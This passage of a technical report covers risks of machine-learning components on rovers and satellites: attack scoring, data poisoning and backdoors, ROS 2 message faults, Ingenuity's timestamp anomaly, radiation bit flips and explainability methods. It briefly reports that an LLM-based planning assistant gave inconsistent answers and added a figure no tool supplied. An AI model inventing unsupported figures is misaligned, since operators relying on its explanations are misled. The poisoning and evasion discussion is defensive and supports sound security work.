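Shigol, Peled and colleagues adapted FRAME to satellites in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, presented in February 2026. They added satellite attacks to FRAME's collection and introduced three sets of weights, in which a higher value means an easier attack.

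| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User segment 1.0, ground segment 0.7, payload 0.4, spacecraft bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

The user segment is customers' terminals and receivers. The payload is the equipment that does the mission's work, and the bus contains the systems that keep the spacecraft running, such as power and attitude control. Shigol and colleagues call the weights heuristic, so the difference between 1.0 and 0.1 does not mean attacks on user equipment are ten times as likely.

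They applied the method to five uses of machine learning, each from a published study. They then grouped the five highest-ranked attacks on each system by goal, and the last column gives the range of the groups' average scores.

| Case | Task of the learned component | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | Choose radio channels that avoid jamming | 6.5–7.0 |
| B | Direct the radio beams of a geostationary satellite | 8.6–9.0 |
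| C | Assign beams and frequencies in a satellite's payload | 8.9 |
| D | Detect interference in satellite signals on the ground | 8.3–8.4 |
| E | Detect faults from temperature, voltage and other readings | 6.3–7.2 |

The most frequent poisoning attack, which corrupts training data, was among the top five in four of the cases and scored 8.42 on average. The most frequent evasion attack, which alters inputs during operation, was among the top five in two and averaged 7.99. There are too few cases for this 0.43 gap to justify protecting training data before camera images.

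Some of the paper's results are inconsistent. Its abstract calls jamming avoidance and fault detection especially vulnerable, yet cases A and E have the lowest scores. The text places case C on board the satellite, but the chart of its scores labels it ground-based, which would raise its access weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

Shigol and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the weights. They describe two scenarios, one lowering the geostationary weight to 0.4 and the other raising it to 0.9. The scores changed, but integrity attacks such as poisoning still ranked highest. Both scenarios varied only the orbit weight, which is the same for every attack on a given satellite, so the change could do little to reorder those attacks. Varying the access weights would be more useful, since poisoning may enter through the ground segment and evasion through the payload.

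None of the five cases involves a robot, and their impact scores do not apply to rovers. The kind of attack that reduces a communications satellite's capacity for an hour could cause the loss of a rover if it targeted the rock detector. The access weights may still help a rover team divide its work. A rock detector that runs on the rover but trains on Earth can be attacked in either place. The scale gives the training store a weight of 0.7 and the detector 0.4 or less, so the team should score the two separately.

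### Protecting the training data

Poisoned training data may affect every copy of a model and remain unnoticed for months. The hardest kind of poisoning to find is a backdoor, which makes the model err only when a certain pattern appears in its input. A rock detector with a backdoor can pass all its tests if no test image contains the pattern.

Mission images come mostly from the team's own archives, so Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned data and expect outsiders to try recruiting an employee before they try to break in. They recommend giving people access only to the data they need and storing a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. People who can edit the images must not be able to change the hashes, since an insider could otherwise replace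 both.

Comparing hashes before training reveals changes to approved files, but not labels that were already wrong at approval. A second person could look for these by relabeling a random sample, though this is more likely to find widespread tampering than a small, targeted attack. If 100 of 10,000 images have false labels, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If an attacker has changed only ten, the chance falls to 26 percent.

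Each retraining gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data. Weber and Franke advise against letting an operational system learn continuously without supervision. The team should instead collect new data, check it for poisoning and train the model under controlled conditions. A digital signature protects an update on its way to the rover, but the rover will still accept a model trained on poisoned data if the team has signed it.

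### Matching defences to stages

| Stage | Defence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Record where every component came from; review reused code and base models | A flaw hidden among millions of weights |
| Training | Restrict access, compare hashes and relabel a sample | A few false labels from before approval |
| Retraining | Test each version on fixed images and keep earlier versions | A backdoor pattern that no test image contains |
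| Operation | Train the model in advance on attacked images with correct labels | New kinds of attack |
| Operation | Check that inputs and outputs are plausible | A wrong output that looks reasonable |
| Operation | Limit who can query the model and how often | An insider with permission |

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, is a common defence against evasion. Shapira and colleagues show how FRAME would score its effect. They multiply an attack's original score by its success rate after the training, so an attack that scored 6.0 and now succeeds only 30 percent of the time gets 1.8. But the original score already includes a success rate, so this counts success twice. If the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time before the training, replacing that rate with 30 percent would halve the score to 3.0. A team that used 1.8 could move on to other risks too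 soon.

Defences can also interfere with operations. Weber and Franke recommend that models give their answers without confidence scores, because attackers in one study needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model when the scores were withheld. Rover operators, however, need those scores to decide which labels to trust. A reasonable compromise is to show the scores only to the operators.

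Shigol and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment every year, after any major software change, and whenever the model is retrained. A rover team that retrains its detector every month would have to repeat the assessment monthly, so the team would need a version short enough to finish before each update.

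## Faults in middleware and onboard computers

Even without tampering, a rock detector can wreck a rover if its images arrive late or radiation changes one of its weights. Retraining the model would fix neither problem because the faults lie in the software and hardware around it.

### How ROS 2 programs exchange messages

A ROS 2 robot runs many small programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another find rocks and a third plan the route. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. The publisher needs no information about its subscribers, so engineers can replace a hand-written rock detector with a learned one without changing the planner.

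By default, ROS 2 carries messages using a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS), which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*. Each program regularly announces itself on the network, and DDS connects a publisher to a subscriber if their topic names, data types and delivery settings are compatible. DDS then delivers the messages as strings of bytes. Under the "reliable" setting, the sender reports which messages it has sent, the receiver replies with the ones it is missing, and the sender resends them. DDS also tracks which programs are still running and can store recent messages for programs that join late.

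A ROS 2 developer can set a deadline for messages, but DDS only issues a notice when a message is overdue, and another program must act on the notice. Reliable delivery doesn't guarantee punctual delivery either, since a message that DDS has to resend arrives late.

### What Space ROS adds

Space ROS is a version of ROS 2 for spacecraft, intended to meet flight software standards, including DO-178C for aircraft software and NASA's own software engineering requirements. Its developers have added two NASA tools that search code for errors without running it, and a tool that measures how thoroughly tests exercise each decision in the code. Other tools trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Space ROS also lets developers control how programs reserve memory, which can otherwise cause unpredictable delays. It runs on RTEMS, an operating system that spacecraft already use.

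These additions help with hand-written code, but they can't show whether a network's weights are right or whether a busy computer will deliver a map on time. The project itself calls Space ROS "a partial solution" in its explanation of how a team can qualify the software for flight.

Space ROS has little flight experience. PickNik (2026), a robotics company that contributes to the project, announced that NASA's Fly Foundational Robots mission will use it. NASA plans to launch the mission in late 2027 to operate a robotic arm in low Earth orbit. Ordinary ROS 2 has flown on the Moon-tracking satellite, and Lupu and colleagues believe this was the first use of ROS on a free-flying spacecraft.

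### Five ways a message can go wrong

A message can be lost, late, out of order, duplicated or corrupted. Suppose a learned position estimator compares each camera image with the previous one and reports how far the rover has moved. If the rover drives at 1.0 metre per second and takes ten images per second, the estimator should report 0.1 metres each time.

| Fault | How it could happen | What the estimator reports |
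|---|---|---|
| Lost | A full queue drops an image | 0.2 metres in one step |
| Late | DDS has to resend an image | 0.1 metres, but after the rover has moved on |
| Out of order | Two images swap places while a node processes them in parallel | 0.2 metres, then −0.1, then 0.2 |
| Duplicated | A relay program forwards an image that the estimator has already received | 0 metres |
| Corrupted | A program fills in the image size wrongly | Any number |

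In the first four cases, the estimator correctly measures the motion between the two images it compares, and the error appears when other software uses the result. If a speed controller divides 0.2 metres by the usual 0.1 seconds, it calculates 2.0 metres per second and brakes unnecessarily. With correct timestamps, it would divide by 0.2 seconds and get the true speed of 1.0 metre per second.

Stored messages can cause problems after a restart. If the route planner crashes and restarts, DDS may send it the last rock map from storage. That map could be several minutes old, and its format would not show its age.

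### How far a rover moves while its map ages

The error from a late map is the rover's speed multiplied by the map's age. A rover moving at 1.0 metre per second with a map 0.5 seconds old has travelled 0.5 metres since the map was made, so a rock that appears 3 metres ahead is 2.5 metres away. Current Mars rovers drive at 4.2 centimetres per second, so the same delay causes an error of about 2 centimetres.

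A timing error can matter more when the rover is turning than when it is driving straight. If the rover turns at 10 degrees per second, an error of half a second puts every rock 5 degrees out of place. A rock 20 metres away then appears about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position.

Several delays can add up. The rock detector that Luna and colleagues tested publishes a map once per second by default, and their rover updates its path twice per second. If each map took 0.2 seconds to compute (an invented figure), the planner could be using information up to 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.7 seconds old. At 1.0 metre per second, the rover would travel 1.7 metres in that time and need up to 1.5 metres more to stop, a total of 3.2 metres. That is harmless with a detector that detects rocks 20 metres away, but with conventional stereo vision, which reaches two or three metres, the rover could hit the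 rock before it stopped. Raising the detector's rate to its maximum of five maps per second would cut the total to 2.4 metres.

Delay is especially harmful in a feedback loop, because the robot keeps correcting an error it has already fixed. The Moon-tracking satellite originally held four camera frames in a buffer at one frame per second, so a picture could be about three seconds out of date. After Lupu and colleagues cut the buffer to one frame, the average pointing error on the next run rose from 200 pixels to 580. The satellite tracked the Moon well only after they also raised the frame rate and reduced how far it turned in response to each picture. They made some of these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

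### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Software can correct for an old image if the image has an accurate timestamp. On 22 May 2021, NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost accurate timestamps for its images during flight.

Ingenuity navigated with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, according to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024). JPL's *Meet the Open-Source Software Powering NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter* (2021) identifies the helicopter's software framework as F Prime, which JPL developed for small spacecraft. Although Ingenuity used neither learned navigation nor ROS, a learned position estimator that combined camera images with motion-sensor data could suffer the same fault.

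NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, describes an anomaly during a flight of the Ingenuity helicopter. Ingenuity was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, take pictures while moving 15 metres south, then fly 50 metres northeast and land. Sensors measured its acceleration and rotation, and the software added up these measurements to estimate its position, velocity and tilt. The controller used the estimate to adjust the flight 500 times per second.

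Small errors build up in such an estimate, so the software corrected it using pictures of the ground, taken 30 times per second for most of the flight. It used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear, and treated any difference between the prediction and the picture as an error in its estimate.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one picture, and every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software then compared each picture with the view it had predicted for a different moment, so it kept correcting errors that did not exist. If the timestamps were off by one picture interval, a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time.

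Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees and drawing spikes of power, but it landed safely about 5 metres from its target. Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the controller enough margin to stay stable despite sizeable errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to stop using the camera in the last part of its descent, and the swinging stopped at that point. The rotors, motors and power supply also handled the extra load.

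The team suspected that taking 13-megapixel colour pictures had overloaded the processor and caused the glitch. It took no colour pictures on the next two flights, as NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) reports, and prepared an update to detect and correct wrong timestamps.

On 22 July 2023, during Ingenuity's 53rd flight, the camera pipeline dropped more pictures than the software update could handle. A program called LAND_NOW, which covered a few dozen kinds of problems, landed the helicopter after 74 of the planned 136 seconds. NASA says the update had worked well for the 46 flights between the sixth and the 53rd, though the first two of those took place before it was installed. NASA also says that several pictures were lost on the sixth flight, while Grip reports only one.

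### Bugs between programs

Faults in how programs interact are common in robotics software on Earth. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 resolved bugs from ten open-source projects and found that 364 arose from interactions. They studied a random sample of 121 of these in detail.

| Where the interaction failed | Bugs | Example |
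|---|---|---|
| Between programs | 83 | A node frees the memory of an old map while another part of it is still reading that map |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | Two controllers both try to move the same joint |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | The planner fails to replan when an obstacle appears |

Wrong connections caused 23 of the 83 bugs between programs, the largest group. For example, if a laser scanner publishes on a topic called "laser_scan" and the mapping program subscribes to "scan", both run normally but no data passes between them. Another 12 bugs came from poor synchronisation, and 13 from messages with missing or badly formatted fields, including timestamps.

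Chen and colleagues could determine how 86 bugs affected the robot. Of these, 27 crashed software, which a monitoring program can detect. Another 16 gave the robot wrong information about itself or its surroundings, and a learned component using that information could produce wrong outputs with no sign of a fault. Seven prevented the robot from ending an action properly. In one case, a robot kept moving at its last commanded speed after a program failed.

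These counts cover mistakes that developers reported and fixed, so a rover team can't use them as failure rates in a risk register. The projects also serve robots on Earth, and Chen and colleagues excluded the middleware itself. The list is more useful to the team as a set of faults to test for.

Lee and colleagues' survey sorts 94 studies by three conflicts between middleware design goals. First, ROS 2 hides where each program runs, which makes programs easy to move but also hides the network problems that delay messages. Second, storing messages and tracking which programs are still running takes network capacity and memory away from urgent messages. Third, as more programs join, each must store more information about the others. A central server reduces that burden, but if it fails, programs may be unable to find one another.

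Much of this concerns robots that communicate by radio. On a single rover with wired computers, the competition between stored data and urgent messages probably matters most. Only about 3.5 percent of ROS 2 publications examine the middleware layer, according to an earlier count that the survey cites.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

Radiation can also corrupt data inside the computer. A particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and the effect on a learned component depends heavily on which bit changes.

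The simple rock detector described earlier has 10,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a rock if its total is above zero. A clear detection had a total of 0.6. Computers often store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the remaining digits.

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.01 | New weight | Largest change in the total |
|---|---|---|
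| Last digit | 0.010000001 | About 0.000000001 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sign | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |

In this detector, only a flip of the highest exponent bit can overturn a clear result. If that bit flips in a positive weight, the detector reports a rock in every image unless the corresponding pixel is completely black. In a negative weight, the same flip makes the detector miss every rock.

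Storing the weights as 8-bit integers saves memory and limits the damage from a bit flip. If 127 represents 0.01, a single flip can change this detector's total by at most about 0.01. Real networks are more exposed because they often apply the same weight across the whole image, and a compressed network still needs a few scale factors that a flip could make enormous.

Bit flips can also corrupt a network's intermediate results, called activations. A corrupted activation usually affects one image, whereas a corrupted weight affects every image until the computer reloads the model.

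### Testing with deliberate bit flips

ECSS suggests flipping bits on purpose, and a team can do this in software:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of images and save its answers.
2. Flip one randomly chosen bit in the weights or activations.
3. Run the network again and record whether the answers stay the same, change, or fail to appear.
4. Restore the bit and repeat several thousand times.

If 200 of 10,000 bit flips in the weights cause a dangerous change, the estimated proportion is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 percent. To estimate how likely a dangerous flip is during a mission, the team also needs the rate of flips in space. Suppose the network has 3 million 32-bit weights and, to use an invented rate, each bit has a one-in-100-million chance of flipping per day. About one bit will then flip per day on average, and the chance of at least one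 dangerous flip in 100 days is about 85 percent. Reloading the weights every morning would not lower that probability, but it would limit each error to a day.

Such a test covers only the numbers that the team chooses to flip. A particle can also freeze a processor or destroy a part, so engineers test hardware in a particle beam. Before Lupu and colleagues' satellite flew, their partners at the Aerospace Corporation exposed seven storage drives of four models to protons while the drives wrote and reread data. One drive failed permanently. For the model they chose, they estimated one interruption every two years that a restart would clear, and a 10 percent chance of permanent failure within two years.

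Checks six and twelve months after launch found no corrupted files. But the drive had been on for only about 45 hours that year, so this is weak evidence for a rover that computes all day. The team also did not test in orbit whether the graphics processor, which runs the network, calculates correctly.

### What protection costs

| Protection | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64 | Errors inside the processor; it usually detects two flips in the same 64 bits but cannot correct them |
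| Two runs with a comparison | Twice the computing | Which of two different answers is right |
| Three runs with a vote | Three times the computing | An error that all three share |
| Limits on weights and activations | A quick check on each value | Wrong values within the limits |

Voting works well against independent errors. If each of three runs has a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong answer, at least two will be wrong only about three times in a million. But if all three runs read the same damaged weight from memory, they will agree on the wrong answer. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the weights, which also triples the memory needed to store them.

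To vote on a result, a rover with one processor must run the same calculation three times in turn. If one run takes 0.2 seconds, three take 0.6, and a rover moving at 1.0 metre per second travels 0.4 metres farther before it has the result. Error-correcting memory and limits on values avoid most of this delay, so they seem a better starting point for a rock detector. A team could reserve voting for calculations that can wait, such as locating the rover while it is parked.

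### Timestamps, deadlines and watchdogs

The simplest protection against late data is to compare each message's timestamp with the current time and reject the message if it is too old. This fails if the timestamp is wrong, as happened on Ingenuity, or if two computers' clocks disagree. Numbering the images as the camera takes them provides a second check. If image 814 follows image 812, the software can detect that image 813 is missing and avoid giving its timestamp to image 814.

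A deadline covers the case where no message arrives. ROS 2 only reports a missed deadline, so the team must write the response, such as stopping the wheels. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) proposes building such responses into the middleware. The middleware would block outdated or out-of-range outputs from a learned model, reserve computing time for the model, and switch to a verified controller when the checks fail. The paper offers only a design, so for now each team has to build these checks itself.

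Limits on queues and message sizes stop old data from piling up. A queue of ten maps, filled at five maps per second, can hold data two seconds old, while a queue of one always holds the newest map. A queue of one would be dangerous for commands, because a later command could overwrite an order to stop.

A watchdog timer restarts a computer unless a program signals regularly that it is still working. On the Moon-tracking satellite, the flight computer's lowest-priority task must signal at least once every 10 seconds. That task runs only when no other task is using the processor, so the watchdog also catches a higher-priority task that has got stuck. Ten seconds is acceptable for a satellite, but a rover moving at 1.0 metre per second would travel 10 metres in that time. Its motor controller needs to stop the wheels much sooner, perhaps after half a second without a new command. Such a limit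 would also have stopped the robot in Chen and colleagues' study that kept moving at its last commanded speed.

A watchdog cannot detect wrong data from a program that is still running, and it can cause failures itself. Before an update in June 2021, Ingenuity's watchdog sometimes blocked takeoff because it detected timing violations as the helicopter prepared to fly. Even with a workaround, the team expected to repeat 15 percent of its takeoff attempts.

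Finally, the team can run the learned component on a different computer from the one that controls the vehicle. Lupu and colleagues ran their network on a commercial processor that a separate, radiation-tolerant microcontroller could switch off. If the commercial processor failed to start, the microcontroller could still send basic data to Earth. A rover could run an independent safety controller on a similar second processor. The link between the two processors can also lose or delay messages, so it needs its own timestamps and deadlines.

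## Decisions that operators cannot explain

A rover can stop in front of ground that looks flat even when every message arrives on time and its memory is intact. Suppose its learned rock detector gives a dark patch a rock score of 0.9, and its planner avoids anything above 0.5. The team on Earth has only a picture of the patch and its score to explain the stop.

### Prediction, explanation and repair

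Engineers call such a detector opaque, a word that covers three problems. Before the drive, nobody could predict how the detector would respond to this patch. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, warns that two inputs that look similar to a person can produce very different outputs. After the stop, nobody can explain what raised the score to 0.9. And nobody can tell whether to repair the training images, the weights, the camera's exposure or the 0.5 threshold.

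A team can solve one of these problems without solving the others. It may learn from tests that the detector always stops the rover at long shadows, and plan routes around them without knowing why. It may also fix the fault by retraining the detector on more shadows, without finding which weights caused it.

### Opacity in the risk register

There are good reasons to give opacity its own entry in the risk register. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) argues that operators of safety-critical spacecraft must be able to trace the reasoning behind autonomous decisions, both to check the decisions and to account for them. When they can't, the mission loses time even if the decision was right. In the invented lunar register, this loss is listed as an unexplained stop that loses the mission one survey site. An entry also has an owner, so someone will work on the problem.

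The argument against giving opacity its own entry in the risk register is that opacity does not itself damage wheels. In Goddard's form of risk statement, it belongs in the opening fact ("Given that nobody can explain the detector's scores"), and the event is a missed rock. Separate entries for opacity and missed rocks could count the same accident twice. On this view, opacity makes the likelihood of a missed rock harder to estimate, because engineers cannot read the detector's rules and must rely on test images. The register lists the likelihood of the dust risk after mitigation as 0.006, which is rank 3. If the team can only place it between 0.002 and 0.02, the rank could be 3 or 4.

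A register can use both treatments. Delays and mistaken overrides should have their own rows, because a clear explanation might prevent them. For the detector's other risks, the team can leave the rank unchanged and write a range beside the likelihood.

### Four ways to explain one image

A saliency map colours each pixel by its effect on the rock score. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A common variant, Grad-CAM, takes maps of the larger patterns that the network's late layers detect, weights each map by its pattern's effect on the score, and adds them into one coarse heat map. Either method would probably highlight the dark patch, but the highlight would be in the same place whether the detector had found a real hollow or misread a shadow.

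Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score among features of the image. Suppose the patch has two features, darkness and a sharp edge. The team edits the image to remove one or both and runs the detector each time, with these invented results:

| Features left in the image | Rock score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Darkness only | 0.5 |
| Sharp edge only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

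Darkness raises the score by 0.4 when the edge is absent and by 0.6 when it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The edge raises the score by 0.2 without darkness and by 0.4 with it, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1).

These values do not show how the two features interact. Alone, the features add 0.4 and 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when they occur together, and the method splits it equally between them. The values also depend on what replaces a removed feature, such as plain grey or average gravel. With 20 features, a full calculation would need more than a million edited images, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values.

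A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the detector near one image. The best-known method, LIME, divides the image into regions, hides random combinations of them, runs the detector on each version and fits a weighted sum to the scores. A large weight on the dark region means hiding it lowers the score. The weights may not apply to the next image, and a different random sample of combinations can change them. The partly hidden images also look unlike anything the camera would take, so the surrogate may describe behaviour that would never occur on the Moon.

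A counterfactual is a change that would reverse the decision, for example "the score falls below 0.5 if the patch is 20 percent brighter". Given this example, operators could wait for the Sun to move and take another picture. However, many changes could reverse the decision, and the smallest may be an invisible pixel pattern of the kind an attacker would use, from which the operators would learn nothing about the ground.

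ECSS warns that explanation methods give only a partial understanding of a model. All four methods describe the detector's calculation without measuring the height of the patch.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its decision. One way to test this is to train a model with a known flaw and check whether the explanation reveals it. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the training images of one class have a marker in the corner, so the model learns to rely on the marker. The model is 98 percent accurate on marked test images and 63 percent on unmarked ones.

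On marked images, the brightest point of a plain saliency map fell on the marker in the corner 96 percent of the time, and Grad-CAM's did so every time. On clean images, the empty corner still affected the model, but the brightest point fell there only 56 percent of the time with plain saliency and 92 percent with Grad-CAM. A team that had only clean images and used plain saliency could easily miss the flaw. A rock detector might have a similar flaw if part of the rover appeared in every training picture of rough ground. ECSS suggests using saliency methods during testing to find inputs that cause unexpected responses. Real flaws may be harder to recognise than a marker in a corner, though.

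Another test replaces some of the trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports this test on two networks that read chest X-rays. The correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was close to zero for one network and slightly negative for the other, so both passed.

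### Whether explanations help people find errors

The heat maps that passed this test were still almost useless for finding mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions per network, from the training hospital and from new sites in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks flagged were wrong. The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, because a network that relies on the wrong part of the image might err more often.

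Adding this measure to a detector based on the network's own confidence raised the detector's error-detection score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Vietnamese images, keeping the more confident half of one network's flags cut the share of false flags from 56.6 to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3 percent. At the training hospital, selecting by the maps made the result slightly worse.

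No doctors took part, so the study doesn't show what a person could do with the maps. X-rays are also very different from images of lunar rocks, though a rover's detector likewise has to work in a place it was not trained on. A rover team could run the same comparison on old images before using transmission time to send heat maps.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports better results from a randomised study with 70 members of the public. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a game-like world and chose the cause from 16 combinations. One group also saw generated counterfactual images, which showed surroundings in which the robot would have acted correctly. This group found the cause 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for the other group, and took no longer.

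That is good evidence that explanations can help people diagnose failures. But the participants knew the robot had failed, whereas rover operators must first decide whether a stop was a mistake. Participants who received explanations also trusted the robot more, even though it had failed in every scenario.

Extra trust is dangerous if accuracy does not rise with it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings gave average trust scores of 8.8 to a model with explanations, 7.3 to a model without them, and 8.4 to their own manual work. One participant's comments and poor results suggested misplaced trust.

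*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a way to measure how often drone operators abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one after receiving an AI's advice, by recording each operator's decision before and after the advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies often produced conflicting results about how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance.

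Evidence from spacecraft operators is scarcer. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe an interface they designed for supervising a satellite controlled by a neural network. The interface shows the network's proposed action beside the action that the safety checks allowed. They leave testing it with operators to future work.

Operators could also ask a language model for an explanation. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about routes for a simulated lunar rover. The planner uses search, so the assistant can consult the planner's code or rerun it under other conditions. With GPT-5.4, the assistant's answers were 90.9 percent faithful to the planner's output and the source documents, compared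 with 26.7 percent for the same model without tools or documents. A second language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human grades about 88 percent of the time on a sample of 50.

The assistant was reliable on simple facts but inconsistent on "how" and "why" questions. When Ho and colleagues asked how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty only breaks ties. For one part of the route, a version that used Claude Opus 4.8 added a figure that no tool had supplied. A learned rock detector would probably be harder to explain this way, because its code contains no readable reasons for the assistant to look up.

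### Simpler models and what they cost

ECSS advises teams to start with the simplest model that could do the job and to consider software without machine learning where possible. It recommends moving to a more complex model only if the simple one cannot learn the pattern and the gain in performance justifies the loss of interpretability. Linear regression and decision trees count as interpretable because a person can follow their calculations. ECSS also accepts that performance can come first in applications that gain nothing from explanations.

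A simpler model may be easier to explain but make more mistakes. If a rover meets 200 dangerous rocks, a neural network that misses 1 percent of them will miss two, while a decision tree that misses 3 percent will miss six. Being able to explain each miss would hardly make up for the extra four. A tree is also readable only if its inputs are. One that uses tilt and motor current may have a few clear rules, but one that uses 10,000 pixels could be as hard to follow as a network. Choosing a simpler model therefore suits motion control better than rock detection.

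Fuzzy systems are a popular compromise for control. They use rules such as "if the target is near and the approach is fast, brake hard", where "near" and "fast" can be partly true, and they blend the rules that apply. A genetic algorithm can tune the rules by repeatedly combining and altering the best sets. *Comparing the Explainability and Performance of Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Fuzzy Systems* (Hobbs, Dunlap and Cohen, 2021) compares controllers of these two kinds trained for satellite docking. It describes the fuzzy system's performance as comparable and its decisions as much more explainable. The abstract does not quantify the difference in performance.

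To move a two-joint arm for servicing satellites, Steffen, Louw and colleagues (2025) added fuzzy rules to a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances accuracy against effort. The combination performed 18.5 percent better than the standard regulator. Engineers can inspect both controllers, so this result does not show how the rules would compare with a neural network.

A team can also keep the network and train readable rules to imitate it. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) did this in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* for a network that lands a craft in a simple lunar lander simulation. They grouped the lander's states into 16 regions and fitted a linear formula to the network's actions in each. The rules matched the network's actions 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for a decision tree with up to 16 outcomes.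 For almost one action in five, the rules would give operators a reason for an action the network did not take.

An opaque model does not necessarily perform better. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that the reported advantages of reinforcement learning depend on the chosen baselines, conditions and measures, and that most of the evidence comes from simulation. On Astrobee, the learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller in simulation and on the ground.

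Another option is to limit what the opaque part of the system decides. Chiu and colleagues use a network to assign a hazard value to each cell of a rover's map, and a conventional planner then uses these values to choose a path. The planner raises a fault if the rover tries to cross a cell whose average hazard exceeds a limit. Operators can find the cell and its value, and check whether the planner applied the limit correctly. They still don't know why the network assigned that value, but they have a much smaller part of the system to investigate.

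### Logs, replay and the wait for the next contact

Most trained models with fixed weights always give the same output for the same input, as ECSS points out. The team can therefore replay a decision on Earth if the rover saved the exact image, the version of the weights and the settings. A heavily compressed image may not be enough, because compression changes the pixels. Replay also lets the team run explanation methods such as LIME on Earth. If LIME needs 1,000 runs of the model at 0.2 seconds each, running it on the rover would occupy the processor for more than three minutes.

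Replay can also help locate a fault. If the copy on Earth also gives the patch 0.9, the fault is probably in the image or the trained model. If it gives 0.2, the team should suspect a flipped bit, a mismatched image or the wrong software version. Different processors can round numbers differently, so the team should first measure how closely the two computers agree on ordinary images.

The log must also show how the programs' results depend on one another. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each program in a ground-based military system record its inputs, its outputs and the earlier results it used. On a rover, the record for each route would identify the rock map used to plan it, and the record for each map would identify the image it was made from. The paper's design stores the records on a blockchain so that no single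 organisation can rewrite them, a protection that a rover run by one team hardly needs. Such records show which data reached the network, but not why the network produced its output.

A rover that saves a one-megabyte image every second produces 28.8 gigabytes in an eight-hour drive, which would take 64 hours to send at an assumed one megabit per second. The rover could instead keep the last 60 images and send them after an unexpected stop, which would take eight minutes. But the rover may not stop when it fails to detect a rock, so it should also send a random sample of routine images. Sampling one in 1,000 would add about 29 images per drive.

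Before deployment, operators can also run a satellite's learned agent on past telemetry from a similar satellite and judge its responses, as *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) suggests. This tests single decisions better than long sequences, because the recorded satellite was responding to its original commands, not the agent's.

The value of sending a rover's images with its first report depends on the time between contacts. Suppose a rover can contact Earth every 12 hours. If it reports only that it has stopped, the team requests the images at the first contact, receives them at the second and sends new orders at the third. If the images arrive with the first report, the team can send orders at the second contact, 12 hours sooner, and still has 12 hours to replay the decision.

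The team should agree before the drive on what would justify an override. A heat map on the dark patch is weak evidence for an override, because it would look much the same whether the patch was a hollow or a shadow. A stereo measurement that shows level ground is much stronger evidence, even if the team never learns why the detector gave the patch a score of 0.9.

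## Monitors, fallback controllers and onboard risk limits

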